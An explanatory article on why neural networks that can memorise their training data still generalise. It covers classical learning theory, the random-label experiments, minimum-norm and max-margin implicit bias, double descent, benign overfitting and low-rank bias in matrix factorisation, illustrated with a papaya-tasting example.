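# Why neural networks generalise better than expected: implicit regularisation, degeneracy and the trade-off between loss and complexity

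## Why good generalisation was a surprise

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function reproduces a collection of examples. The network is useful only if it also gives right answers on new inputs, which is called generalisation. Modern networks often have many more parameters than training examples, enough to store every training answer. Classical statistics gave reason to expect that such a function would do badly on new inputs. But many of these networks do well, and researchers still disagree about why.

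A small example helps to fix the terms. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, imagine someone who wants to tell from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will taste good. Suppose she tastes 20 papayas and writes down, for each, the two measurements x (both between 0 and 1) and a label y, tasty or not. She has n = 20 training examples. A small network for the job could be

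f(x) = c + Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, aⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to 20.

Each of the 20 terms is a hidden unit. It takes a weighted sum of colour and softness, adds a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative. A final step converts f(x) into a probability that the papaya is tasty. Each unit has four parameters (two weights in aⱼ, plus bⱼ and vⱼ), so with c the network has d = 81 parameters. The letter w stands for one setting of all 81.

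The training loss L(w) is the average of −ln p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network gives to the true label. If the network gives a papaya a 0.9 probability of being tasty, the loss on that papaya is 0.105 if it is tasty and 2.303 if it isn't. Training usually means stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and makes a small change to w to lower the loss on that batch.

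The error is a cruder measure, the fraction of papayas that the network gets wrong. Training error is the error on the 20 papayas she tasted. Error on new data is the probability of a mistake on a new papaya from the same island, which she can estimate from papayas she kept out of training (a test set). The generalisation gap is the error on new data minus the training error. If the network gets all 20 right and then misjudges three in ten new ones, the gap is 30 percentage points. A network can have a small gap and still be inaccurate. Guessing by coin flip, for example, gives almost no gap but is wrong half the time.

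### The classical argument

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when learning from samples works, starts from a problem of selection. Suppose someone tastes 20 random papayas from an island to test a rule she fixed beforehand, such as "tasty if softness is above 0.5". The rule's error on those 20 papayas is an unbiased estimate of its error on the whole island. If training instead picks a rule after the tasting for doing well on those same papayas, its error on them is no longer an unbiased estimate. With enough rules to choose from, some useless rule will match all 20 labels by luck.

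The model class is the set of all functions that the architecture can express by some setting of its parameters. Uniform convergence means that, with high probability over the draw of the sample, training error is close to error on new data for every function in the class at once, rather than for a single function. Training error is then a reliable estimate of error on new data for whichever function training picks.

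Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David work through the simplest case, a class of N functions of which one is perfectly right. Call a function bad if its error on new papayas exceeds ε. A bad function gets a random papaya right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets all n right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−εn). The chance that at least one bad function looks perfect is at most the sum of the separate chances, N·e^(−εn). To push that below some small δ, it is enough to have

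n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A similar argument covers the case where no function in the class is perfect. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has an error on new data that exceeds its training error by at most √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The number of examples the formula requires grows only with the logarithm of N, but it is still very large for neural networks. Suppose each rule is a rectangle in the colour–softness square, with papayas inside it labelled tasty and those outside it not tasty. A computer stores the four edges as 64-bit numbers, so N is at most 2²⁵⁶, and the formula requires 1,805 papayas for an error below 10% with 95% confidence. For the same error and confidence, the 81-parameter network requires about 36,000 examples, and a network with 1.65 million parameters, small by today's standards, requires about 730 million.

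Counting functions overestimates how many examples are needed, because many functions label any given sample alike. A direct geometric argument for rectangles, set as an exercise in the same textbook, lowers the bound from 1,805 examples to 176. The relevant quantity is capacity, or how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary labels. For two-label problems the standard measure is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. It is four for rectangles. Given any five papayas, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest also contains the fifth, so no rectangle can exclude the fifth alone. Capacity need not match the number of parameters. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter and infinite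 VC dimension.

In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved the central theorem, that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its capacity is finite. The bound on the gap weakens as capacity grows, so a small class is safer. But a class that is too small underfits. If the tasty papayas form a ring in the colour–softness square, for example, no rectangle can separate them from the rest. To allow a large class while limiting complexity, one can arrange a sequence of classes (one rectangle, two rectangles, and so on) and pick the function with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that rises with the capacity of the class it needs. The everyday version is explicit regularisation, a penalty or procedure added on purpose to limit complexity. Weight decay, for instance, adds a multiple of the sum of squared parameters to the loss.

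Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a class of functions needs finite capacity only for a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution of the data. A large class with no penalty for its size may still generalise very well if it happens to suit the actual distribution, though without a guarantee. In practice, statisticians nevertheless came to expect poor generalisation. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, quotes the standard textbook by Hastie and colleagues, which warns that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly.

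### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran a simple test of that expectation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took a standard image collection, replaced every training label with one drawn at random, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane", and trained the same networks with the same settings as before. Because the images no longer carried any information about their labels, one would expect training to stall or at least slow down badly.

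Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The architectures were a reduced version of Google's Inception network (with and without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network), a reduced AlexNet, and two fully connected networks, with one and three hidden layers of 512 units. All had between 24 and 35 parameters per training image. The errors below, in per cent, are calculated from the accuracies in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), the updated version of the paper. "Regularisers on" means weight decay, plus random cropping of the images for Inception with batch normalisation and for AlexNet.

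| Network | Parameters per image | Test error, true labels, regularisers on | Test error, true labels, regularisers off | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 33 | 10.95 | 14.25 | 0.00 | 90.22 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 33 | 17.00 | 18.00 | 0.00 | 89.88 |
| AlexNet | 28 | 18.78 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 35 | 46.65 | 47.61 | 0.00 | 89.52 |
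| Fully connected, 1 layer | 24 | 49.61 | 49.49 | 0.66 | 89.39 |

With true labels and no regularisers, all five networks reached zero training error. With random labels, they still reached zero or nearly zero training error, but test error was 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. Changing only the labels therefore raised the Inception network's generalisation gap from 14 to 90 percentage points. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor.

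Not all the networks trained on true labels generalised well. The fully connected networks had a gap of nearly 50 points between training and test accuracy. They did far better than chance but far worse than Inception, even though they had a similar number of parameters and also fit the training data perfectly. How well a network generalises after a perfect fit therefore depends heavily on its architecture.

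ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, gave a similar but less clear-cut result. The full-size Inception V3 network fitted random labels with a training error of 4.80%, without any retuning. With weight decay and dropout (which blanks out random units during training), the error was still only 8.82%. On true labels, switching off every regulariser raised test error from 22.16% to 40.20%. This is a large increase, but random guessing would give an error of 99.9%, so the network kept most of its ability to generalise. Most of the increase came from removing data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. With augmentation as the only regulariser, test error was 27.05%. Augmentation adds knowledge about images, such as the fact that a cropped dog is still a dog, so it is odd to group it with penalties on complexity. On CIFAR-10, weight decay did not stop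 Inception or the fully connected networks from fitting random labels, but AlexNet failed to converge.

Zhang and colleagues also scrambled the pixels or replaced the images with noise, and the networks still fitted the training data. When they corrupted only a fraction of the labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted. The networks learned the remaining signal and memorised the corrupted labels.

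A short construction in the same paper shows how few weights a network needs to memorise n examples. It projects the examples onto a line, with the direction chosen so that they land at n different places. Each example gets one hidden unit, which switches on just before that example's place. The first unit therefore affects every example, the second affects all but the first, and so on. Setting the output weights in order then corrects one example at a time without disturbing those already done. The network needs 2n weights plus one for each input feature. That is 42 for the papayas, so the 81-parameter network can match every one of the 1,048,576 ways of labelling 20 of them (provided no two are identical). For CIFAR-10, at the image size used in the experiment, it is about 102,000, while the smallest network in the table has 1.2 million.

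### What the experiment excludes

The random-label results show that the set of functions SGD can reach is not small enough to explain good generalisation alone. Before these results, the classical account could be defended by supposing that SGD reaches only a small part of the model class, and that the theorem applies to that part. Uniform convergence over such a small class would keep the gap between training and test error small whatever the labels are. On random labels, every function has an error of about 90% on new images, so a small gap would have required a training error of about 90% as well, but the training error was zero.

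The same reasoning rules out Rademacher complexity as an explanation. Rademacher complexity is the average, over random labellings by +1 and −1, of the best match that any function in the class achieves. Training on random labels comes close to measuring it directly, as *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also observes. If the class can match every labelling, its Rademacher complexity is at the maximum and the resulting bound guarantees nothing. Uniform stability, which measures how much a training procedure's output can change when one example changes, fails for a different reason. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same for true and random ones.

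However, the argument treats the reachable functions as one fixed set, when the functions that SGD reaches from true labels may be much simpler than those it reaches from random labels. A bound that depends on the data can therefore be small for true labels and large for random ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues report the statistician Mikhail Belkin's remark that the experiment does not rule out classical bounds of this type, such as those based on the margin by which the network scores the right label above the others.

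The simplest data-dependent guarantee uses held-out images, from which Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) derive tight bounds in *Generalization in Deep Learning*. If training and tuning never used the 10,000 test images, the trained network can be treated as a rule fixed in advance. The probability that its true error exceeds its test error by more than 1.2 percentage points is then at most 5%. This is a strong guarantee for one network, but it doesn't explain why that network generalises well.

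Wilson goes further and denies that there was ever a mystery. He points out that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that puts probabilities directly on functions, behaves the same way when some labels are corrupted. It fits CIFAR-10 perfectly, including the bad labels, and its predictions get gradually worse as the corruption increases. He also argues that older bounds can account for good generalisation in models that can fit random labels, if the bounds weight functions unequally before any data are seen. He notes too that many large language models are not overparameterised. He is right that the behaviour isn't unique to neural networks, but these bounds don't explain where a network's preference for certain functions comes from or why it suits photographs.

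Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 copies of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. With true labels, the copies made similar predictions on unseen images. With one fixed set of random labels, they all matched the training set almost perfectly, but their predictions for any one test image were confident and spread evenly over the ten classes. Attri and Guth read this as a sign that networks use no built-in preference when they memorise. The evidence seems too thin for that, because a preference for simple functions could operate in both cases and still leave many equally complicated functions that fit the random labels.

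### Prior and posterior

The standard way to express such a preference in Bayesian statistics is a prior, which gives every parameter setting w a probability p(w) before we taste anything. For a network, the usual choice is to draw each parameter independently from a bell curve, much as programmers do when they start a training run. Each parameter setting computes a function, so a prior over parameters also defines a prior over functions. Even when the prior over parameters looks simple and was not designed to favour any function, the prior over functions can be very uneven. If the settings that compute "tasty when soft" take up a thousand times as much of the prior as the settings that compute some jagged rule, then "tasty when soft" starts out a thousand times as probable.

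Once the labels are observed, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each w by the probability that w assigns to those labels, then rescales the results to sum to one. This new distribution is the posterior. Because L(w) is an average of negative logarithms, the probability that w assigns to all n labels is e^(−nL(w)), so the posterior is proportional to p(w)·e^(−nL(w)). If one setting's average loss is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of about 7 after 20 papayas and nearly 500 million after 200. Two settings that fit equally well keep the ratio they had in the prior, however much data there is. SGD does not compute this posterior, and experiments are needed to find out how closely it approximates it.

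In the papaya network, infinitely many settings of the 81 parameters fit the 20 labels perfectly, and many of them would predict badly on a new papaya. The training loss is the same for all of them. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) write in *Deep learning*, a review of the statistical theory, that training algorithms appear to favour some of these settings over others. The question is how they do this, and why the settings they favour predict well.

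## Linear models that fit their data perfectly and still predict well

Part of the puzzle already appears in linear regression. The model predicts a number from d features as w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d, and the training loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true values. With more features than examples, infinitely many settings of w usually bring this loss to zero. The model is simple enough that we can work out by hand which of these settings gradient descent finds and when that setting predicts well.

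### The smallest perfect fit

If one papaya has colour 0.2, softness 0.4 and a sweetness score of 1, a perfect fit requires 0.2w₁ + 0.4w₂ = 1. This is one equation with two unknowns, and its solutions include (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3).

Gradient descent moves w against the gradient of (w·x − 1)², which is 2(w·x − 1)x. Since 2(w·x − 1) is a number, every step is along the direction of x, (0.2, 0.4). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 1.25, w moves to (0.5, 1) and then to (0.75, 1.5). The error halves with each step, and w converges to (1, 2). The Euclidean norm of this solution (the square root of the sum of squared weights) is 2.24, the smallest of any perfect fit. The norm of (5, 0), which also fits perfectly, is 5.

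The same holds for n examples. The gradient is always a weighted sum of the n feature vectors, so gradient descent from zero never leaves their span, the set of all such weighted sums. SGD doesn't leave it either, because each batch contains some of the same vectors. Suppose training ends at a perfect fit w\*. Any other perfect fit is w\* + u, where u·xᵢ = 0 for every example, since otherwise some prediction would change. That makes u perpendicular to every example and therefore to w\*, and Pythagoras gives

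‖w\* + u‖² = ‖w\*‖² + ‖u‖².

If the rows of a matrix X are the examples and y lists their targets, then w\* = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y fits the data perfectly, and every other perfect fit has a larger norm.

The loss has no penalty on the norm, so this bias is implicit. It depends on the starting point. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that training with very small steps ends at the perfect fit closest to where it started. Starting from (2, 0), the papaya example would end at (2.6, 1.2), because no update changes the part of w perpendicular to the data.

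A rule with a small norm is smooth in the sense that changing the features by Δx changes the prediction by at most ‖w‖·‖Δx‖. But the norm depends on the units. If we record softness in units ten times smaller, the papaya's softness becomes 4 and gradient descent ends at a different rule. For a new papaya with colour 1 and softness 0, the old rule predicts a sweetness of 1 and the new one predicts 0.012. Each rule fits the training example perfectly and has the smallest norm of any rule that does, in its own units. Whether the smallest-norm fit predicts well depends on the choice and scaling of the features.

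### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) studied what happens as the number of features grows past the number of examples. They took 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and computed N random features of each image. Every feature was a wave of random frequency across the space of pixel values. They fitted only the weights on these features, and used the minimum-norm solution whenever many solutions fitted equally well.

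As N grew, error on new digits at first followed the classical U, falling and then rising. It peaked at N = 10,000, the smallest number of features that allowed a perfect fit, where the model was useless as a classifier. Error then fell again, to below the bottom of the U, and was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features. This pattern is called double descent, and the point where a perfect fit first becomes possible is called the interpolation threshold. Wilson points out that physicists had described similar curves as early as 1989.

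The peak comes from the model having just enough freedom to fit every data point. Suppose two papayas have softness 0 and 0.1, and each has a true sweetness of 1, but someone records the second as 1.2. The model has two features, a constant 1 and the softness. Only one line passes through both points, and its slope is 2, so it predicts a sweetness of 3 for a papaya of softness 1. The slope is this large because the fit divides the recording error of 0.2 by the small difference in softness, 0.1.

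If we add a third feature that is unrelated to sweetness and happens to be +1 for the first papaya and −1 for the second, many solutions fit the data. The one with the smallest norm has weights of about 1.10, 0.06 and −0.10. Its norm is 1.10, compared with 2.24 for the line. For the papaya of softness 1, it predicts between 1.06 and 1.25 as the third feature ranges from −1 to 1. The useless feature helped because a small weight on it was enough to absorb the recording error.

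Beyond the threshold, adding a feature cannot raise the smallest norm that fits the data, because the old solution still fits with zero weight on the new feature. Belkin and colleagues found that the norm and the test error both peaked at the threshold and fell beyond it. In a smaller demonstration, they fitted one curve to ten data points using 40 random hidden units and another using 4,000. The norm, rescaled to make the two comparable, fell from about 695 to about 159, and the second curve looked much smoother.

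Belkin and colleagues also prove that, for data without noise, the minimum-norm fit approaches the true function as the number of examples grows. Their error bound is proportional to the sum of the two functions' norms. The proof assumes that the true function belongs to the same family of smooth functions as the fit, and the bound is useful only if the true function's norm is small. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that, without an assumption of this kind, no theorem connects the low norm of a single fitted function to good generalisation.

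### Double descent in deep networks

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the same curve in deep networks. They trained ResNet18s, a standard family of image networks, at widths up to the standard 64. Each network made 4,000 passes through CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels wrong. As width increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which training error approached zero, and then fell again. Without wrong labels, the peak on CIFAR-10 flattened into a plateau, but there was still a peak on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

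The position of the peak depends on more than the number of parameters, since more label noise and data augmentation both moved it to larger networks. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error close to zero. They propose that test error peaks when this number is close to n. Longer training raises the effective model complexity, so a large network should pass through the peak as it trains. In their experiments with noisy labels, test error did fall, rise and fall again during training.

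More data can also make a network predict worse, by bringing it to the point where it can only just fit the data. On a German-to-English translation task, some networks did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in linear models as the number of examples approaches a fixed number of features.

Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that the linear mechanism carries over to deep networks, but they call this an open question. In practice, stopping training early usually removes the peak, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* reports that when label noise is high relative to the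 number of examples, test loss eventually rises again after the second descent, and models of intermediate width do best.

### Is the number of parameters the wrong measure?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that in models other than deep networks, double descent comes from what researchers put on the horizontal axis. Belkin and colleagues had also found double descent in decision trees. They grew a single tree until it could have no more leaves, then added parameters by averaging over more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the size and number of trees separately. They found that test error followed a U or L shape as tree size increased, and fell steadily as the number of trees increased. They could move the peak or remove it by changing the point at which they stopped growing one tree and started adding more.

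A similar switch occurs implicitly in linear regression. Until the number of features N reaches the number of training examples n, each new feature gives the model one more weight to fit. Beyond that point, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to ordinary least squares on only n combined features, which are the directions in which the training data vary. Adding more raw features improves these combinations, but there are still only n of them.

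Curth and colleagues measure complexity on one scale by writing each prediction as a weighted sum of the n training labels, f(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x)·yᵢ. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over test inputs. A model that averages the k nearest examples has n/k effective parameters. In the example of the two papayas, the line's prediction at softness 1 is −9y₁ + 10y₂, so it has 2 × (81 + 100) = 362 effective parameters there. With the third feature added (and equal to 0 for the new papaya), the prediction is about 0.50y₁ + 0.55y₂, and the effective number is 1.1. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this measure, the curves for trees, boosting (which adds small trees one after another) and linear regression all returned to a U shape.

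This is a good reason to stop treating a raw parameter count as a measure of complexity. However, the effective number of parameters decreases beyond the threshold only because the procedure picks the minimum-norm solution, so the correction still relies on an implicit bias. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, and it is unsettled whether a similar correction would work for them.

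### Benign and tempered overfitting

Double descent leaves open how well a model can predict after fitting noisy data perfectly. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) work out when overfitting is "benign", meaning that the minimum-norm solution predicts almost as well as the best possible rule despite fitting all the noise.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples with ten independent features that have variance 1 and carry all the useful information, and another 100,000 that have variance 0.0001 each and carry none. The minimum-norm solution depends on the data only through the products xᵢ·xⱼ between examples, which form the matrix XXᵀ. In the product of an example with itself, the small features add up to about 100,000 × 0.0001 = 10. In the product of two different examples, their contributions have random signs and nearly cancel, leaving about 0.03.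 The small features therefore add roughly 10 to the diagonal of XXᵀ and almost nothing elsewhere. Weight decay with a penalty of 10 on the useful features would change the equations in the same way.

The fitted function is then a smooth function of the ten useful features, nearly the same as weight decay would have produced, plus a narrow spike at each training example that makes up the difference between the smooth part and the noisy label. The 100,000 small features of a new input have almost nothing in common with those of any training example, so the spikes hardly affect its prediction.

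For this to work, the noise has to spread over many directions of low variance. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the data along its independent directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), and define two effective ranks of what remains after the k largest:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} μᵢ) / μ_{k+1} and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} μᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} μᵢ².

*Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) describes r_k as a truncated version of the usual effective rank in statistics, total variance divided by the largest variance. Both ranks count the remaining directions if their variances are equal, and are smaller if a few dominate. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. Overfitting is benign if, as n grows,

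r₀/n → 0, k\*/n → 0 and n/R_{k\*} → 0.

In words, the total variance must be small compared with n times the largest variance, and there must be far fewer important directions than examples and far more unimportant ones. In the example above, the three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Up to constants, noise then adds k\*/n + n/R_{k\*}, or 2% of its own variance, to the squared error. If the small features had variance 0.01 instead, the implied penalty would be 1,000 and the weights on the useful features would be about half their proper size. The first condition excludes this case, because its ratio would rise to about 1.

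These conditions are demanding. Bartlett and colleagues find that they hold for a much narrower range of data when the number of directions is infinite than when it is finite and grows faster than n. The result also applies only to the Euclidean norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for other norms, whether a model that fits its data perfectly still predicts well can depend on whether the data are Gaussian.

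When the conditions fail, overfitting can still be tempered, meaning that with more data the fitted noise keeps the error above the best possible level but does not make it grow without limit. For instance, if the number of unimportant directions is always 2n, the ratio n/R_{k\*} stays at one half for any amount of data. Copying the label of the nearest training example also leads to tempered overfitting. This rule fits every training label, and if one in ten is wrong, it repeats a wrong label for about one new input in ten, even with unlimited data. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly corrupted labels seem closer to tempered than to benign overfitting, since their test error rose steadily with the corruption, but settling the question would require training on a series of increasingly large datasets.

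### A flexible class with a soft preference

Wilson denies that such results were ever mysterious. He attributes them to a flexible model class combined with a soft inductive bias, which he defines as a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Unlike a hard bias, a soft bias does not remove any functions from the class.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial, f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼxʲ, with a penalty Σⱼ γʲwⱼ² where γ is greater than 1. The penalty is heavier on high powers than on low ones, so the model uses high powers only as much as necessary to fit the data. Wilson shows that a polynomial of order 150 with this penalty describes simple and complicated curves reasonably well and can also fit pure noise perfectly. He also compared polynomials of order 2 and order 15 with a penalised polynomial of order 15. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised one matched or beat the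 others at every size of training set and for every target he tried.

The polynomial is closely related to minimum-norm regression, because penalising wⱼ by γʲ has the same effect as dividing the feature xʲ by γ^(j/2) and using the ordinary norm. Among the polynomials that fit the data perfectly, the one with the smallest penalty is therefore the minimum-norm solution for the rescaled features. The high powers become low-variance directions, which the model can use to fit noise with little effect on its overall shape.

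In this polynomial, however, someone specified the penalty and chose γ. Wilson accepts that researchers are only beginning to understand how the preference arises in neural networks and why it changes with scale.

### What fixed features leave out

In all these linear models, the features are fixed before training. Wilson writes such a model as f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of features. In a neural network, f(x) = w·φ(x, v), and training adjusts both w and v, so the network learns its own features. He considers this the main thing that sets neural networks apart, though other methods can also learn features to some extent.

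His example is predicting the angle at which a face is turned. Two photographs of different people at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, so a method that compares pixels will treat them as dissimilar. A network can learn features that place these photographs close together, and can then predict an angle of 60 degrees after training only on angles far from it. The conditions for benign overfitting take the variances of the features as given, so they cannot explain why training would produce features with only a few useful directions, each with large variance.

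The derivation of the minimum-norm solution also fails when the features change during training, because it assumes that every update is a weighted sum of the same n vectors, and those vectors change with the features. Belkin and colleagues note that SGD from zero provably finds the minimum-norm solution if only the last layer is trained. For networks that train every layer, they cite considerable experimental evidence of a similar bias but only partial theory.

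The papaya network also needs a different starting point. If all 81 parameters start at zero, every hidden unit outputs zero and every output weight is zero, so the gradient is zero for every parameter except the constant c. The network would then predict the same probability for every papaya, however long it trained.

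## How gradient descent chooses among perfect fits

With squared error, gradient descent stops when it reaches a perfect fit, and in a linear model this is the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. Classifiers usually minimise −ln p instead, where p is the probability the model gives the true label. This loss never reaches zero because p never reaches 1, so the weights keep moving after the model classifies every training example correctly. Even with tiny steps and no randomness, they drift toward particular classifiers.

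### The widest margin

A linear classifier with weights w classifies a papaya with features x as tasty if w·x is positive. Write the labels as y = +1 or −1, and let the score of an example be q = y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss on each example is ln(1 + e^(−q)), which is roughly e^(−q) when q is large. If some w classifies every training example correctly, the data are linearly separable, and doubling that w lowers the loss without changing any prediction. The weights therefore grow without limit under gradient descent, and only their direction affects the predictions.

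*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that the direction of the weight vector w converges to that of the maximum-margin separator. The margin is the distance from the classifier's boundary to the nearest training example, which equals the smallest score divided by ‖w‖.

The examples closest to the boundary determine the direction of w because each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−q), where q is its score. If one papaya has a score of 1 and another a score of 2, the first counts 2.7 times as much. Once the weights are ten times larger, the scores are 10 and 20, and the first counts 22,026 times as much. Eventually, only the closest examples (the support vectors) have any real influence on w.

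Now rescale the limiting direction to a vector ŵ that gives the support vectors a score of exactly 1. Late updates are positive combinations of support vectors, so ŵ = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ with every αᵢ ≥ 0. Let v be any other vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. Then

v·ŵ = Σ αᵢyᵢ(v·xᵢ) ≥ Σ αᵢ = Σ αᵢyᵢ(ŵ·xᵢ) = ‖ŵ‖².

Since v·ŵ is at most ‖v‖·‖ŵ‖, v cannot be shorter than ŵ. So ŵ is the shortest vector with all scores at least 1, and its margin, 1/‖ŵ‖, is the widest possible. Unlike in regression, the starting point does not matter, because its contribution stays fixed while the weights grow.

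The direction of the weights converges very slowly. If the support vectors have score g, training raises g at a rate proportional to e^(−g), so g ≈ ln t after t steps and the loss falls as 1/t. Soudry and colleagues show that w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t), where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The error in direction therefore shrinks as 1/ln t. Halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

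Another experiment trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 400 and 4,000, training error fell from 0.07% to zero and training loss from 0.002 to 0.00003. Error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because the growing weights made the network more confident about the images it still misclassified. Stopping when held-out loss began to rise would therefore have produced a worse classifier. But most of the drop in held-out error, which was 12.4% at pass 50, came before training error reached zero, so this run is only weak evidence that a growing margin matters much in practice.

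### What carries over to networks

The argument applies only to models where scaling up all the parameters increases the scores but leaves the predictions unchanged. A network is homogeneous of order k if multiplying all its parameters by any α > 0 multiplies its output by αᵏ. The papaya network is homogeneous of order 2 if we remove the constant c. Doubling the other 80 parameters doubles the output of each hidden unit and the weight on that output, so f(x) becomes four times as large.

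Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study the normalised margin, which is the smallest score divided by ‖w‖ᵏ. They assume that the total training loss drops below ln 2 at some point. A single misclassified example adds at least ln 2 to the loss, so the network must then classify every training example correctly. From that point on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and its difference from the exact normalised margin goes to zero.

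The result is weaker than for linear classifiers in two ways. First, Lyu and Li prove only that the direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, the counterpart of a zero gradient in a problem with constraints. For linear classifiers these conditions guarantee the widest margin, but Vardi notes that in networks such a point may not even be a local optimum. Second, the margin is measured relative to the size of the parameters, and in a fully connected network of this kind it gives only a lower bound on the distance between an example and the boundary. There are generalisation bounds based on such margins, but Vardi adds that it is unclear whether they are tight enough to apply to realistic amounts of data.

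In Lyu and Li's experiments, the normalised margin of a convolutional network on MNIST kept rising after the network fit the training data perfectly. This happened even when the network had bias terms, which their proof doesn't cover. With a fixed step size, the margin reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, it reached 0.0012, but by then the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far lower than ordinary training reaches.

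### Small starting weights and low rank

Suppose ten people have each rated some of ten papaya varieties, and we want to fill in the missing ratings. In the simplest kind of table, each rating is the taster's generosity times the variety's quality. Any table is a sum of patterns of this form. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value, and the table's rank is the number of patterns with non-zero strength.

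We can write the table as a product AB of two 10 × 10 matrices and train both by gradient descent on the known ratings. This is a two-layer network without the max(0, ·) step. AB can be any 10 × 10 table, so writing it as a product does not limit its rank. But in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues found that training from small weights led to tables with a low nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. They conjectured that, as the starting weights and the step size go to zero, gradient descent finds the perfect fit with the lowest nuclear norm.

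The growth of a single pattern shows where such a preference could come from. Let its strength be σ = ab, let the correct strength be s, and start with a = b. Gradient descent with tiny steps on the loss ½(ab − s)² changes a at the rate (s − ab)b and b at the rate (s − ab)a, so

dσ/dt = (s − σ)(a² + b²) = 2σ(s − σ).

Because of the factor σ on the right, a pattern grows slowly while it is weak. Take two patterns with correct strengths 4 and 1, both starting at 0.000001. The stronger one reaches half its correct strength at time 1.9, when the weaker one has reached only 0.00004. If both start at 0.1 instead, the weaker one is at 0.22 when the stronger one is halfway. Training from small starting weights therefore adds patterns nearly one at a time. If the first few fit all the known ratings, the gradient vanishes and the rest stay close to zero. When ratings are missing, the patterns affect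 one another's growth, so this calculation is only a guide to the full problem.

More layers strengthen the effect. With N equal factors, the same derivation gives dσ/dt = N·σ^(2−2/N)·(s − σ). For three layers, the weaker pattern has grown by a factor of about 2.4 when the stronger one is halfway, compared with 45 for two layers. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Cohen and colleagues (2019) found experimentally that depth increases the preference for low rank. They also found that the nuclear norm predicts the outcome well only when there are many observations, in which case the table with the lowest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank.

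*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives an example in which the table with the lowest nuclear norm does not have the lowest rank. In a symmetric 4 × 4 table, the entry in row 1, column 3 is 1, and the entries in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3 are both 100. Their mirror images are also known, and everything else is missing. The completed table with the lowest nuclear norm, 400, has rank two and no entry above 100. A table of rank one also fits the known entries. Its rows are assigned the numbers 1, 100, 1 and 100, as are its columns, and each entry is its row's number times its column's number. This table has a nuclear norm of 20,002 and fills some of the gaps with 10,000. Training from infinitesimally small weights finds the table of rank one.

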